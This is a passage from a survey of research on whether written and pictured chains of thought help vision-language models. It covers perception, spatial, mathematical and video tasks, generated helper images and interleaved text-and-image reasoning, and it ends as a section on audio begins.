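The method that set the record in 2023 now lowers the scores of all three models. Results on a third set, which Yu and colleagues built from eight kinds of visual question, suggest that the effect depends on the task. Accuracy on geometry rose for all three models, by 14.8 points for Qwen3.5-9B, while accuracy on medical images and everyday photographs fell for all three. This resembles the split between calculation and perception expected from the text results, but on M³CoT algebra and geometry scores fell too. Yu and colleagues limited outputs to 512 tokens on M³CoT and 1,024 on their own set, which may have cut off some of the longer calculations.

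## Written reasoning about images: mathematics, perception and space

Vision-language models can now follow a chain-of-thought prompt without fine-tuning for the task, so researchers can show one model the same picture twice and change only whether it writes out steps. Jin and colleagues did this with 14 models that had no special reasoning training, from the small Gemma-3 4B to GPT-4.1. Half of their 12 tasks test perception, such as reading text in a photograph, and half test reasoning. The clearest average effects, in percentage points, were:

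| Task | Change with a chain |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1 |
| Questions about several images | +4.9 |
| Science | +2.9 |
| General knowledge about a pictured subject | −3.3 |
| Locating a described object | −4.6 |
| Counting objects | −4.8 |

One mathematics question shows four angles along a straight line, labelled x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2, and asks for x. Answering directly, Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose 168. When it wrote out a chain of thought, it added the fractions, set the total equal to 180 and got the correct answer, 144. Once a model has read the four labels, the rest is algebra, and the chain helps as it would in a text problem.

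In a counting question with nine objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed seven and answered 7. Writing the list did not help it find the other two. The losses on perception tasks are consistent with the drop in face recognition that Liu and colleagues found.

When given several images, the models tended to describe each one and then compare the descriptions. On logic and algorithm puzzles, larger models tended to gain from written reasoning, while smaller ones often did worse. In one puzzle, the model sees a 3 × 3 grid of kiwis in which rot spreads to neighbouring fruit every minute, and has to work out how long the rot takes to reach them all. As with the shuffled cups, each state of the grid depends on the one before, but the model also has to read the starting grid correctly.

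These averages come from small samples. Most tasks had 200 questions, and each model answered each question once with some randomness, so a 5-point change in one model's score on such a task is 10 answers. Averaging over 14 models makes chance a less likely explanation, though they all answered the same questions. The result for locating objects has another weakness, because both prompts asked for an option letter and the task has no options.

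Jin and colleagues also tested eight reasoning models and compared six of them with their base models. The five open models improved only slightly on average. The sixth, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, improved on many kinds of reasoning, including by 24.7 points on algorithmic puzzles. That gain includes the effect of Google's training, so it doesn't measure the effect of the written chain alone. But it is evidence against any general claim that long written chains can't help with pictures.

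### Seeing, inferring and looking again

Jin and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini break mathematics and logic questions into smaller ones to find out where models failed. Some sub-questions needed the picture, such as whether two shapes are similar, while others needed only text, such as solving an equation that follows from the picture. Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual sub-questions than on the text-only ones, and their visual scores tracked their scores on the full problems more closely.

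A manual check found that 93.0% of the mathematics sub-questions and 88.5% of the logic sub-questions were sound. But no one matched the two kinds for difficulty, so part of the gap may exist because the text questions were easier.

In more than 80% of the errors on logic puzzles, the model described the picture correctly but drew a wrong conclusion from it, for example about a pattern in the shapes. Better perception alone wouldn't fix these errors.

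Jin and colleagues next tested whether models look back at the image as they reason. They cut each chain into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark two kinds of reflection. Verbal reflection, such as "my earlier assumption might be wrong", peaked midway through the chain. Visual reflection, such as mentioning the need to double-check the image, declined steadily from the start.

The decline may partly reflect how visual reflection was defined. The instructions given to GPT-4.1 also counted plain descriptions of the picture, and a chain naturally begins by describing the picture. A model that described a diagram once, correctly, and then did ten lines of algebra would show the same decline.

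The models' attention weights, which measure how much each new token draws on earlier ones, showed a similar shift. As Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking wrote a long chain, its weights moved away from the image and towards its own text. Some of this shift occurs because the text grows while the number of image tokens stays fixed. If a model spread its attention evenly, an image of 1,000 tokens would receive 91% of it after 100 tokens of reasoning and 20% after 4,000, although the image might still be just as useful to the model.

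Jin and colleagues found more direct evidence of shallow checking when they covered essential details of images with mosaics. The reasoning models produced more statements of doubt about both the image and their reasoning, but seldom declined to answer.

### Thirteen tests of spatial reasoning

Questions about space are a useful middle case between mathematics and perception, since they may require several steps but always depend on where things are. Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about position, depth, viewpoint and motion. They report in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* that chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average.

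The detailed results for seven open general-purpose models give an average loss closer to 2.5 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a typical case, scored 62.68% with the plain prompt and 59.68% with a chain of thought, and did worse with the chain on 11 of the 13 sets. Its largest loss, almost 8 points, was on a set about depth and distance.

The largest average loss, 4.5 points for InternVL3.5-38B, is less convincing. More than half of it came from two test sets, and on one the model's score fell from 30.6% to 12.7%. Most models scored about 25% on that set when they were given a blank image, so InternVL3.5 probably often failed to give a usable answer.

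The plain prompt only told the model that it was a spatial-reasoning assistant and should solve the question, so some of the supposedly direct answers may have included a short chain of thought.

Kancheti and colleagues also tested eight reasoning models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives average accuracy over the 13 sets with a chain and with the plain prompt:

| Model | With a chain | Plain prompt |
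|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 59.68% | 62.68% |
| Vision-G1 | 63.26% | 62.85% |
| ThinkLite | 62.61% | 62.74% |
| GThinker | 62.52% | 39.38% |
| TreeVGR | 61.11% | 62.60% |
| VL-Rethinker | 60.99% | 62.18% |
| ViGoRL | 60.68% | 62.52% |
| Vision-R1 | 58.86% | 59.60% |
| R1-Onevision | 46.88% | 47.84% |

The base model scored 62.68% with the plain prompt and 59.68% with a chain. Six of the eight trained models, using chains, scored above 59.68%, but seven scored below 62.68%, two of them by less than 0.2 points. The training therefore seems to have improved the chains, but usually only enough to recover the accuracy the base model lost by writing them.

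GThinker scored 23 points lower when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, but it often responded to that prompt with an endless run of blank lines. Its training had evidently tied it to one output format, so the drop is little evidence of how well it could answer directly. The other seven models' scores differed by less than 2 points between the two prompts.

The losses nearly disappear in OpenAI's models. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's average by 0.50 points, GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.39 and GPT-5-mini's by 0.08, and lowered GPT-5's by 0.65 and GPT-5-nano's by 1.23. The GPT-5 models may have reasoned before the visible reply under either prompt, so their figures are weaker evidence of the prompting's effect.

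Kancheti and colleagues suggest that shorter chains protect the OpenAI models. GPT-5-mini wrote about 350 characters per question, compared with about 3,600 for the open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Hidden reasoning weakens this comparison too, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking lost only 0.64 points with its long chains, less than GPT-5-nano lost.

### Answers about a blank image

If a model reasons from what it associates with the words in a question, its chain of thought should change little when the image is blank. Kancheti and colleagues tested this by replacing every image with a plain grey image and adding the option "Cannot determine from the image", which became the correct answer.

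The base model chose that option 76.41% of the time with the plain prompt and 43.4% with a chain. The weights and questions were the same, so asking for a chain made the model much more likely to give a definite answer about a scene it couldn't see. Most of the trained models did even worse. GThinker gave the correct answer 5.55% of the time and Vision-R1 7.29%.

For one question, ViGoRL was given a plain grey image and asked where a cave was in relation to some trees. It wrote that the cave entrance "appears to be at the bottom of the image", gave coordinates for it and answered that it was below the trees. ViGoRL seems to have guessed from how such scenes usually look and then described the guess as an observation, as the small models of 2023 did with the magnets.

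ViGoRL's prompt also encouraged this answer. It required coordinates in the reasoning and a choice of the most relevant option if the right one was unclear. The usual instructions for one of the 13 question sets even forbid a reply of "insufficient information". The scoring may also have added errors. Under the printed instructions, the model that marked the answers had to record no choice for a reply of "Cannot determine", which could penalise a correct refusal that didn't name an option's letter.

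These problems make the trained models' very low scores hard to interpret. The 33-point gap within the base model is better evidence, because its two prompts differed only in the request for reasoning. But that gap measures how readily a model invents a scene when it has no evidence, and a real photograph provides some evidence. With the real images, the same request lowered the base model's score by 3 points.

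### Why a chain can lower accuracy

The two studies suggest three possible causes. A long chain may draw attention away from the image, the wording of the question may lead the model to guess, or training mainly on mathematics may have weakened other skills.

The third explanation can't be the whole one, because chains of thought also lowered the scores of general-purpose models that hadn't had this training. Two of the reasoning models, ViGoRL and TreeVGR, were trained specifically on spatial reasoning and still scored 1.6 to 2 points below the base model's result with the plain prompt. Too much mathematics may well explain why the open models in Jin's comparison gained so little from training, but no one has tested this by training the same model on a broader mixture.

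Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, tested the other explanations on two-choice questions about position and depth. Across 2,850 questions, chains of thought significantly lowered the accuracy of six of eight open models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points, while InternVL3.5-8B gained 2.5 points. Much of the loss came from computer-drawn scenes of overlapping shapes. Without those scenes, three models lost accuracy and one gained.

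Replacing each chain with neutral text of the same length, set apart from the answer, kept all eight models within 2.3 points of their direct scores, so length alone wasn't the problem. Showing the image again after the chain recovered at most 0.8 points, less than expected if the main problem were that attention to the image had faded. These chains were limited to 512 tokens, though, and fading attention could still lower scores with much longer ones.

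The answer depended mainly on the content of the chain. Zhang drew pairs of scenes that were identical except for which of two overlapping shapes was in front, then scored how closely the answer followed the picture, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (always). Qwen3-VL-8B scored 62.3 when it answered directly. Zhang then kept the chain the model had written for one scene, removed its conclusion and swapped in the other scene. The score fell to 8.4.

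The result was the same for photographs. Mirroring a photograph reverses the answer to a question about left and right. Across seven models, the average score was 69.6 with direct answers and 3.4 with a fixed chain. In 125 cases, the chain stated a false relation about the original photograph, and having the image never led a model to correct its answer.

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to base its answer on its own written steps, so writing down a wrong relation can lead to a wrong answer. Zhang examined 3,014 cases, all with overlapping shapes, in which a model was right when it answered directly but wrong when it wrote out a chain of thought. In 57% of these cases, the last relation the model wrote was false. In another 24%, it was true, but the model drew the wrong answer from it, mostly when the question stated the relation in reverse. For example, a model might correctly write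 that the circle is in front of the square, then answer incorrectly when asked whether the square is behind the circle.

To confirm that the written relation was responsible, Zhang replaced the first spatial claim in each chain with the true one and let the model continue. In this oracle condition, five of the six models scored 14 to 35 points higher than when they answered directly. The models could use the right facts when the text contained them, which resembles GPT-3's result on ScienceQA with correct explanations.

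The wording of the question seems to influence which relation a model writes. About 70% of the false relations agreed with the suggestion in the question. For example, a model asked whether the hexagon was on top tended to write that it was. *See, Think, Use* (2026) finds a related weakness in two families of models. The models' answers generally followed what they had perceived, except when an image contradicted a common expectation. Asking the model to locate the objects first corrected this, as long as it located them accurately.

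When a chain misstated a relation, the correct information had often reached the language model, so the image encoder can't have caused those errors. For three open models, Zhang trained a simple classifier on the internal state at the word where the chain stated the relation. The classifier identified which shape was really in front with 88–93% accuracy, even among chains that had made the same claim.

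Writing can also correct a faulty visual shortcut. Many of the models judged depth by assuming that the object lower in the picture is closer. Writing a chain reduced reliance on this shortcut in all 13 open models that Zhang tested for it. On scenes designed to make the shortcut useless, three models that relied on it heavily gained 3.5 to 4.8 points with a chain, but Molmo-7B, which had judged the overlap well when it answered directly, lost 13.1 points.

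A chain of thought therefore helps with a spatial question mainly when the model describes the spatial relation more accurately than it would have answered the question directly. This partly explains why average effects are often small. On 767 questions from other benchmarks, nearly all about real photographs, the effect ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.3.

### Thinking on and off in late 2026

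The models in Jin's and Kancheti's studies date mostly from 2024 and 2025. Zhang also tested six frontier models on harder scenes of overlapping shapes and found that writing a chain of thought didn't hurt their performance, because their descriptions of the scenes were as accurate as their direct answers.

The models differed when Zhang swapped in a scene that contradicted a model's own correct description. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon followed the new image. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4, which ran with reasoning switched off, followed their descriptions, as the open models had. Claude and GPT-6 reasoned again before giving their final answers, and may have checked the image then. This also means their direct scores could include some hidden reasoning, so the result shows that a visible chain did them no harm but doesn't show how much reasoning helped.

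Running hybrid models with thinking on and off gives a cleaner comparison. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) does this with 12 open-weight models on BedBench, a set of 13 tasks which it introduces. The tasks use computer-generated objects, most of them built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks. Thinking raised accuracy by 13.9 points on counting the different colours in an object and by 13.8 points on judging whether an object would fit into a container. The prompts for thinking mode also explained how to break each task down, so they may account for part of these gains.

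Both tasks have steps that a model can easily put into words, such as listing colours or comparing dimensions. To estimate the total number of blocks, however, the model has to combine two views of the object and avoid counting a block twice. For Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, average accuracy on this task fell from 37.4% without thinking to 19.8% with a budget of 4,096 thinking tokens. Their average accuracy on the number of colours rose from 49.0% to 59.2% with 2,048 tokens, then levelled off.

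When the model had to give the exact number of blocks of every colour, thinking raised the average score only from 0.7% to 1.0%, while people scored 93.3%. The researchers also read 44 chains that had led to wrong answers on BedBench tasks. In 42 of them, the model had misread the image, and it often continued without correcting the mistake.

As in Zhang's study, the missing information was often available inside the model. A small program trained on the image data that Qwen3.5-27B's language model receives could recover all the colour counts for 65.0% of objects, while the model itself could do so for only 3.0%. Fine-tuning raised the model's score to 68.6%. When the researchers then asked which colours were most common, it answered correctly 35.0% of the time from the images and 74.2% of the time when given its own counts as text. Written counts therefore helped the model considerably once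 fine-tuning had taught it to produce them, which ordinary thinking had not done.

Recent results on mathematics and logic with diagrams depend on whether a model can finish its chain of thought. *You Only Think Once* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 on six benchmarks. Each cell gives accuracy with a short direct solution, then with thinking.

| Benchmark | 0.8B | 2B | 4B |
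|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 15.3 → 14.0 | 44.2 → 40.1 | 65.9 → 68.3 |
| MathVerse | 28.3 → 24.9 | 49.9 → 51.5 | 54.6 → 61.9 |
| MathVista | 50.6 → 50.9 | 65.5 → 70.9 | 77.2 → 82.3 |
| LogicVista | 35.3 → 33.6 | 55.7 → 49.9 | 61.1 → 68.7 |
| We-Math | 54.8 → 53.7 | 75.5 → 77.1 | 80.9 → 89.5 |
| DynaMath | 45.3 → 46.8 | 68.3 → 70.4 | 72.8 → 80.2 |
| Average | 38.3 → 37.3 | 59.9 → 60.0 | 68.7 → 75.2 |

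The 4B model gained on all six benchmarks, by 6.5 points on average. The two smaller models gained nothing overall. When they finished a chain, they were usually right, but they often repeated themselves or ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, which counted as wrong. They would reread an unclear diagram, write that the reading might be wrong, and start again. This may partly explain why small models lost accuracy on Jin's logic puzzles.

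As in text mathematics, turning thinking off only shortened the chain. The 4B model still wrote about 2,000 tokens per problem in direct mode, compared with 9,100 with thinking, so the full benefit of writing steps is probably larger than 6.5 points.

Longer reasoning isn't always better, even when the model finishes. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, found that four models could make single visual judgements, such as the number of objects, without writing anything. The models struggled more with questions that combined several such judgements. On those questions, the answer formed during the reasoning, often well before the model stopped writing. Stopping the model once the answer had formed cut reasoning tokens by about three quarters on two general benchmarks and raised accuracy by about 3 points.

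### Sequences of events and video

A chain of thought seems to help when a model has to check several claims against one picture. In *MM-CoT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a multiple-choice test whose options are short sequences of events, such as a dog seeing a ball, jumping and catching it. Only one option both fits the image or video and makes sense as cause and effect. The others contain something that isn't in the scene or an event that couldn't follow from the one before. Image questions have four options and video questions have five.

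| Model | Images, single-step: direct → chain | Videos: direct → chain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 46.2% → 61.6% | 28.0% → 41.2% |
| GLM-4.5V | 61.0% → 70.5% | 14.0% → 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 63.6% → 71.6% | 17.5% → 28.5% |

All but one of these gains are larger than any of the averages in Jin's study. The task does require the picture, since GPT-5's score on the single-step image questions fell from 63.6% to 14.6% without it. But much of the task is comparing the options and rejecting impossible sequences, which is closer to logic than to counting or locating objects.

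The size of the gains is uncertain. In their main results, Chen and colleagues report a score of 58.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B on the single-step image questions, not 46.2%. From that starting point, the chain would add less than 4 points instead of 15. When answering the video questions directly, two of the three models scored below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. In the main results, five models, including Qwen2.5-VL-72B, got all of the hardest video questions wrong. Problems with reading or scoring the answers may have affected results both with and without the chain.

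Smaller models show the opposite effect. *Learning to Group and Order* (2026) compares the two kinds of prompt for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B on benchmarks that mostly test perception in images, 3D scenes and videos. Both models were clearly less accurate with chain-of-thought prompting.

The best-matched evidence on video comes from *VideoAuto-R1* (2026), which compares direct answers with chains of thought in three models trained to reason about video (Video-R1, Time-R1 and VideoChat-R1). Chains gave consistent gains mainly on Video-MMMU, which asks models to apply what a lecture or demonstration has taught. On questions about recognising an object or an action, the models often described the video again, went through the options one by one and gave the same answer as they had without a chain.

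## Pictures as reasoning steps

Many errors in written reasoning about images begin when a model describes the image in words. A visual chain adds pictures to the reasoning, so the model can process an intermediate result as an image instead of relying on a description. The source of the pictures matters because a crop can show only what the original image contains, while a generated picture can add a helpful line or an object that was never there.

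### Cropping, drawing by code and generating

In the simplest kind of visual chain, the model re-examines the input image. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, could crop, enlarge and rotate a user's image partway through its reasoning and continue from the result. When the model crops the image to a distant sign and enlarges it, the sign is represented by many more image tokens.

In one controlled test, cropping the image added very little to a written plan. *Can Image Generation Help Visual Reasoning?* (Yu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 43 questions about small objects, having it write down which region to enlarge. The model got 69.77% right with the plan alone and 72.09% when it also received the crop, a difference of one question. The test allowed only one crop, chosen before the model began its answer, so it is weak evidence about models such as o3 that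 crop as they reason.

In a second kind of visual chain, the model draws by writing code. With Visual Sketchpad (2024), it writes short programs that draw on the image, for example to add a line to a geometry diagram. It can also call specialist programs that detect objects or estimate depth. *Reasoning with Image Generation* (Singhi, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared Sketchpad with text-only reasoning in three models. Gemini-3.1-Pro judged which of two marked points was closer to the camera with 99.2% accuracy using Sketchpad and 91.7% without it. Much of that gain probably comes from the depth program, which adds information the model lacks. On puzzles with a missing piece, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 29.5% to 16.7% with Sketchpad, although there were only 26 puzzles.

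The third kind generates new images. *Imagine while Reasoning in Space* presents Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought, in which a model draws a maze as it works through it. ThinkMorph (2025) trains a unified model on solutions that alternate between text and pictures, a format called interleaved reasoning. *Oddin* (Ko, Kim and Kang, 2026) cites both as doing better than text chains on certain tasks.

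Both methods involve training for particular tasks, but a model without such training can call a separate image generator instead. Singhi and colleagues gave GPT-5 pictures in which dashed lines connected numbers to letters. GPT-5 matched the numbers to the letters correctly 48.5% of the time without tools and 73.5% of the time when it could first have a generator redraw the lines as solid.

### Thirteen pairings on ten tasks

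Yu and colleagues tested whether generated pictures help across a wider range of questions, using a procedure with three steps:

1. The vision-language model sees the image and the question but must not answer yet. It writes a hint of one or two sentences describing a helper picture that would make the question easier, such as an enlarged panel with its legend labelled.
2. An image generator draws the helper from the hint and the original image.
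3. The vision-language model answers with the original image, the hint and the helper all in view.

They paired each of three vision-language models (two sizes of Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.6V Flash) with each of four generators, and paired Gemini 3.0 Flash with Google's Nano-Banana. Across these 13 pairings and ten tasks, generation lowered accuracy in 106 of 130 comparisons, by 3.7 points on average. Averaging the published results for each task gives these changes in percentage points:

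| Task | Average change |
|---|---|
| Whether an object would fit in a place | +13.1 |
| Visual logic | −0.8 |
| Visual puzzles | −1.3 |
| Charts | −2.4 |
| General spatial questions | −3.2 |
| Where objects are in a scene | −4.1 |
| Scenes a robot might face | −4.3 |
| Mathematics with diagrams | −5.3 |
| Reasoning across text and images | −7.2 |
| Finding small objects in large photographs | −21.0 |

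The two extreme tasks largely offset each other. Without them, the average loss is still about 3.6 points.

Gemini had the best score without pictures on eight of the ten tasks, but it also lost the most with them, 6.9 points on average. Two unified models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro-7B, drew their own helper pictures, and each lost accuracy on eight tasks. On mathematics, BAGEL gained 8.1 points, while Janus-Pro lost 9.4.

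The baseline prompt told the models to return only the final answer, so these comparisons are with direct answers. To see how pictures compare with a text chain, Yu and colleagues also had Qwen3-VL-8B reason in words on three of the tasks, with and without helpers from a generator called FLUX.1-Kontext:

| Method | Charts | Mathematics | Robot scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 40.8% | 61.2% | 44.3% |
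| Generated picture | 38.7% | 57.3% | 42.8% |
| Text chain | 56.6% | 63.7% | 36.7% |
| Text chain and generated picture | 51.2% | 60.8% | 28.8% |

The text chain raised accuracy by 15.8 points on charts and 2.5 on mathematics but lowered it by 7.6 on robot scenes. Text chains have also lowered accuracy on other spatial tasks. Adding a picture lowered accuracy on all three tasks, with or without the text chain. On charts and robot scenes, the picture lowered accuracy more when the model also used a text chain.

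### Bad hints and faulty pictures

Yu and colleagues examined 10 to 20 failures from each benchmark they sampled. The hint was bad in 66% of these failures, the picture was faulty in 28%, and the model drew the wrong conclusion from a usable picture in 6%.

The cause of failure varied by task. In mathematics, puzzles and spatial questions, bad hints accounted for 70–100% of the failures, often because the hint specified a generic crop that left out necessary information. With charts and small objects, the hint usually identified the right detail, but the generator lost or changed it, as when it drew a large white stool for a question about a small blue one.

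These labels describe what was wrong in each failure, but they don't show that the model would have answered correctly without the picture. Yu and colleagues tested this more directly on 191 visual-search questions by keeping the hint fixed and changing only the image that followed it. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 60.21% with the hint alone, 58.64% with a second copy of the original image, and 49.74% with a generated helper image. Adding an image therefore did little harm, and most of the loss came from what the generator drew. These scores are comparable only with one another, because the main experiment, where the same pairing scored 69.6%, used different settings.

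On the 43 questions from this set where the model asked for a crop or an enlargement, the real crop scored 72.09% and the generated version 51.16%. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 5 to 37 points. Because the hint alone scored 69.77%, the gap reflects the harm done by redrawing the image much more than any benefit from cropping it. The generated helper still lowered accuracy by about 10 points across the full set when the model was told to ask for all relevant objects, text and numbers to be preserved.

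Yu and colleagues found that correct pictures helped modestly in an oracle condition, where they gave Qwen3-VL-8B the right helper picture directly, without using a hint or an image generator. Accuracy rose from 47.3% to 49.8% on jigsaws, from 44.7% to 49.8% on mazes and from 65.4% to 67.5% on questions with several linked steps. When the model wrote its own hints and Nano-Banana drew the pictures, all three scores fell below the direct-answer baseline. When Nano-Banana instead followed a fixed instruction written for the task, scores rose by 0.7 points on jigsaws and 2.2 on a spatial task.

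The only task with consistent gains was judging whether an object would fit in a given place. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 13 pairings, by up to 23.8 points, and was unchanged in the other. Yu and colleagues suggest that pictures help here because the question is hypothetical and a picture can show the object in that place. In support of this, accuracy fell in 12 pairings on questions from the same benchmark about where objects already were.

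The evidence for this exception is weaker than the main results suggest. When Yu and colleagues kept the hint fixed, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.05% with the hint alone and 60.95% with the hint and the picture, a difference of two questions out of 105. Results for the unified models were also inconsistent, as BAGEL gained 25.7 points on this task while Janus-Pro lost 9.5.

Drawing more pictures didn't reliably help either. Over ten successive edits, each starting from the previous helper picture, accuracy on charts and mathematics stayed below the baseline. On robot scenes, accuracy rose and fell but ended 3 points higher. When the Qwen models could choose whether to draw, they did so on only 2–12% of questions, and their accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of the baseline.

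### Telling the model what to draw

If bad hints are the main problem, better instructions about what to draw should help. Like Yu, Singhi and colleagues tested untrained models with an image generator, but their prompts included human-written examples of a useful drawing strategy for each task. To predict a collision, for example, the model had the generator draw a line along the moving object's path. All three models did better on all six tasks than they did without tools.

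The strategies were essential. These are Gemini-3.1-Pro's results on four of the tasks:

| Task | No tools | Pictures, no strategy | Pictures, human strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting collisions | 60.3% | 60.0% | 69.7% |
| Combining two views of a room | 52.0% | 49.3% | 59.0% |
| Tracing dashed lines | 71.5% | 72.8% | 89.0% |
| Judging depth | 91.7% | 90.3% | 94.6% |

On a fifth task, counting partly hidden objects, pictures raised the average error from 8.9% to 12.1% without a strategy but lowered it to 7.1% with one. So without guidance, an image generator was little or no use to a strong model, as in Yu's study.

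A human-written strategy could also help by teaching the model how to approach the task, even without a new picture. To separate these effects, Singhi and colleagues kept the prompts and code tools the same but replaced the generator with a function that returned the image unchanged. Gemini's accuracy at tracing lines fell from 89.0% to 77.5%, compared with 71.5% without tools. The generated picture therefore accounted for 11.5 of the 17.5 points gained. Scores on the other five tasks also fell without it.

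Besides a good strategy, the room task required the generator to turn two partial views into a floor plan. Its plans varied so much that another model had to choose the best of ten. With a single plan, Gemini scored 51.0%, below the 54.5% it scored without a generated picture.

Singhi and colleagues checked 120 of the generated pictures by hand and found that 75% showed what the model had asked for. The final answer was correct 87% of the time when the picture matched the request and 43% when it didn't. Some of that gap may arise because some questions are harder both to draw and to answer.

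A model can sometimes find its own good drawing strategy. Singhi and colleagues had Gemini propose strategies, try them on up to 100 problems with known answers and revise them. This raised its line-tracing score from 72.8% to 87.3%, close to the result with a human strategy. Qwen-3.5-27B, with a cheaper generator, gained less than 3 points from the same search. Even with a good strategy, a typical question cost about $0.16 and took 76 seconds with drawing, compared with $0.01 and 38 seconds without tools.

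### Models trained to draw while reasoning

Training might teach a model both what to draw and how to use the drawing. But to show that the pictures themselves help, a study has to compare that model with one trained similarly to reason in words alone. Otherwise, the gain could come from the extra training.

The best comparison of this kind comes from geometry. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Unlocks the Aha Moment in Geometric Interleaved Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B to alternate between written reasoning and code for drawing diagrams, and trained a text-only version for comparison. They tested both on 1,025 school problems:

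| Training | Text only | Text and diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 68.13% | 62.48% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 71.21% | 74.83% |

After fine-tuning alone, drawing lowered accuracy by almost 6 points. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model had learned to imitate the pattern of alternating text and diagrams without making the diagrams useful to the next step. Reinforcement learning then rewarded useful diagrams as well as correct answers:

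$$R = \mathbb{1}(Y = Y^*) + \beta\,(C_{\text{geo}} + C_{\text{perc}} + C_{\text{sem}})$$

The first term rewards an answer $Y$ that matches the correct one, $Y^*$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the three diagram checks. $C_{\text{geo}}$ checks that the code runs and the diagram satisfies the conditions in the problem, $C_{\text{perc}}$ checks that another model finds the diagram legible, and $C_{\text{sem}}$ checks that the diagram contains the objects the reasoning refers to. Removing any one of these checks lowered accuracy to about 66%, below the text-only version's 71.21%.

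The 3.6-point advantage over text is the clearest evidence that a model can benefit from drawing as it reasons. The comparison somewhat favours drawing, because the text-only version had no diagrams to earn these extra rewards. Zhang and colleagues also selected problems that call for a diagram. Yet Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 78.24% with diagrams that did much worse on the same checks, so high accuracy didn't require good diagrams. It may have had an advantage, because Gemini 2.5 also produced the solutions used to build the dataset.

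In *ThinkMorph-SSL*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain, but they don't compare it with a text chain from an equally trained model. They first trained BAGEL on about 271,000 examples of restoring altered images, such as scrambled or greyscale ones, and describing the result. They then trained it on about 180,000 questions with solutions that interleave text and pictures. Its accuracy across 12 benchmarks was on average 11.33 points higher than that of the original BAGEL writing a text chain, so the gain combines the effect of the pictures with that of roughly 450,000 training examples.

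That baseline was also weak on the hardest spatial tasks, where BAGEL's text chains often ended without an answer. On SpatialViz, a test of mental visualisation, the trained model scored 33.22%, against 12.97% for the text chain. The original BAGEL scored 33.56% by answering directly, so the trained model's 20-point lead over the text chain was no improvement on direct answering. The trained model also scored below direct answering on three other benchmarks, by 5.9 points on one and less than a point on the other two, but it averaged about 9 points higher across all 12.

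An experiment on the original BAGEL suggests why training might be necessary. On 500 spatial questions, the model scored 47.4% with a text chain and 41.2% when it had to draw a picture first. Replacing its drawing with a correct one raised the score only to 42.0%, so the model's main difficulty was using the picture, even if drawing it was hard too.

After training, the pictures appeared to matter more. Gu and colleagues compared attempts at the same question with and without a generated picture, on a benchmark of questions about several views of a scene. Accuracy was 31.3% with a picture and 18.5% without. However, the model chose when to draw and had been trained largely on solutions that interleaved text and pictures, so attempts without a picture may have been unusual in other ways.

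Forcing a trained model to leave out its pictures gives a more direct test. *Model Guides You How to Draw* (Gao, Lu et al., 2026) did this with MathCanvas, a unified model fine-tuned to draw while solving mathematics problems. Of the problems classified, MathCanvas solved 28.2% only with pictures and 26.3% only without them. Some of these differences would occur between any two random attempts, but the near balance suggests that drawing had little overall benefit. The comparison may overstate the value of pictures, since the model had less practice at answering in this way without them.

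Gao and colleagues also found a way to stop some unhelpful drawings early. Their method measures how much a partly formed picture relies on the written plan and on the original image, and abandons the picture if it relies little on either. For a similar model, Bagel-Zebra-CoT, this raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 43.9% to 47.0% and cut the computation used for pictures by 57%.

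Interleaved examples made up about 10% of the training data in the later stages for SenseNova-U1.5, a newer unified model. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SenseNova-U1.5* that the model scored 56.3% on a set of questions where drawing is meant to help, up from 47.5% for its predecessor. On a second such set, it scored 29.6%, down from its predecessor's 35.0%. Neither result includes a text chain, and the two models differ in much more than their use of pictures.

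Ko and colleagues compared text-only reasoning with interleaved reasoning, which mixes text and images, on seven visual tasks whose answer is an image. Using the same weights for both, SenseNova-U1.5 averaged 39% with text chains and 52% with interleaved reasoning. Interleaving raised its score from 10% to 63% on connecting dots in order but lowered it from 56% to 25% on sliding puzzles, and text chains scored higher on three of the seven tasks. The choice of tasks favoured interleaving, because Ko and colleagues included only those on which interleaved reasoning already succeeded more than 20% of the time.

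They then trained the model to replace each intermediate picture with a short block of learned tokens that it never turns into an image. Average accuracy rose to 65%, and the model generated 84% fewer tokens per problem. This version also had extra training on successful solutions, so the 13-point gain over interleaved reasoning doesn't come only from removing the pictures. But the model did at least as well on average without drawing its intermediate steps, so it may not have needed finished images to get the benefit of those pictures.

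## Reasoning in words about sound

Most chains of thought about sound are written as text, because most audio-language models take in a recording and answer in writing. Speech is a useful test of what those chains do, because a recording of someone talking contains both words that could have been typed and information that is lost in any transcript.

### What reaches the language model

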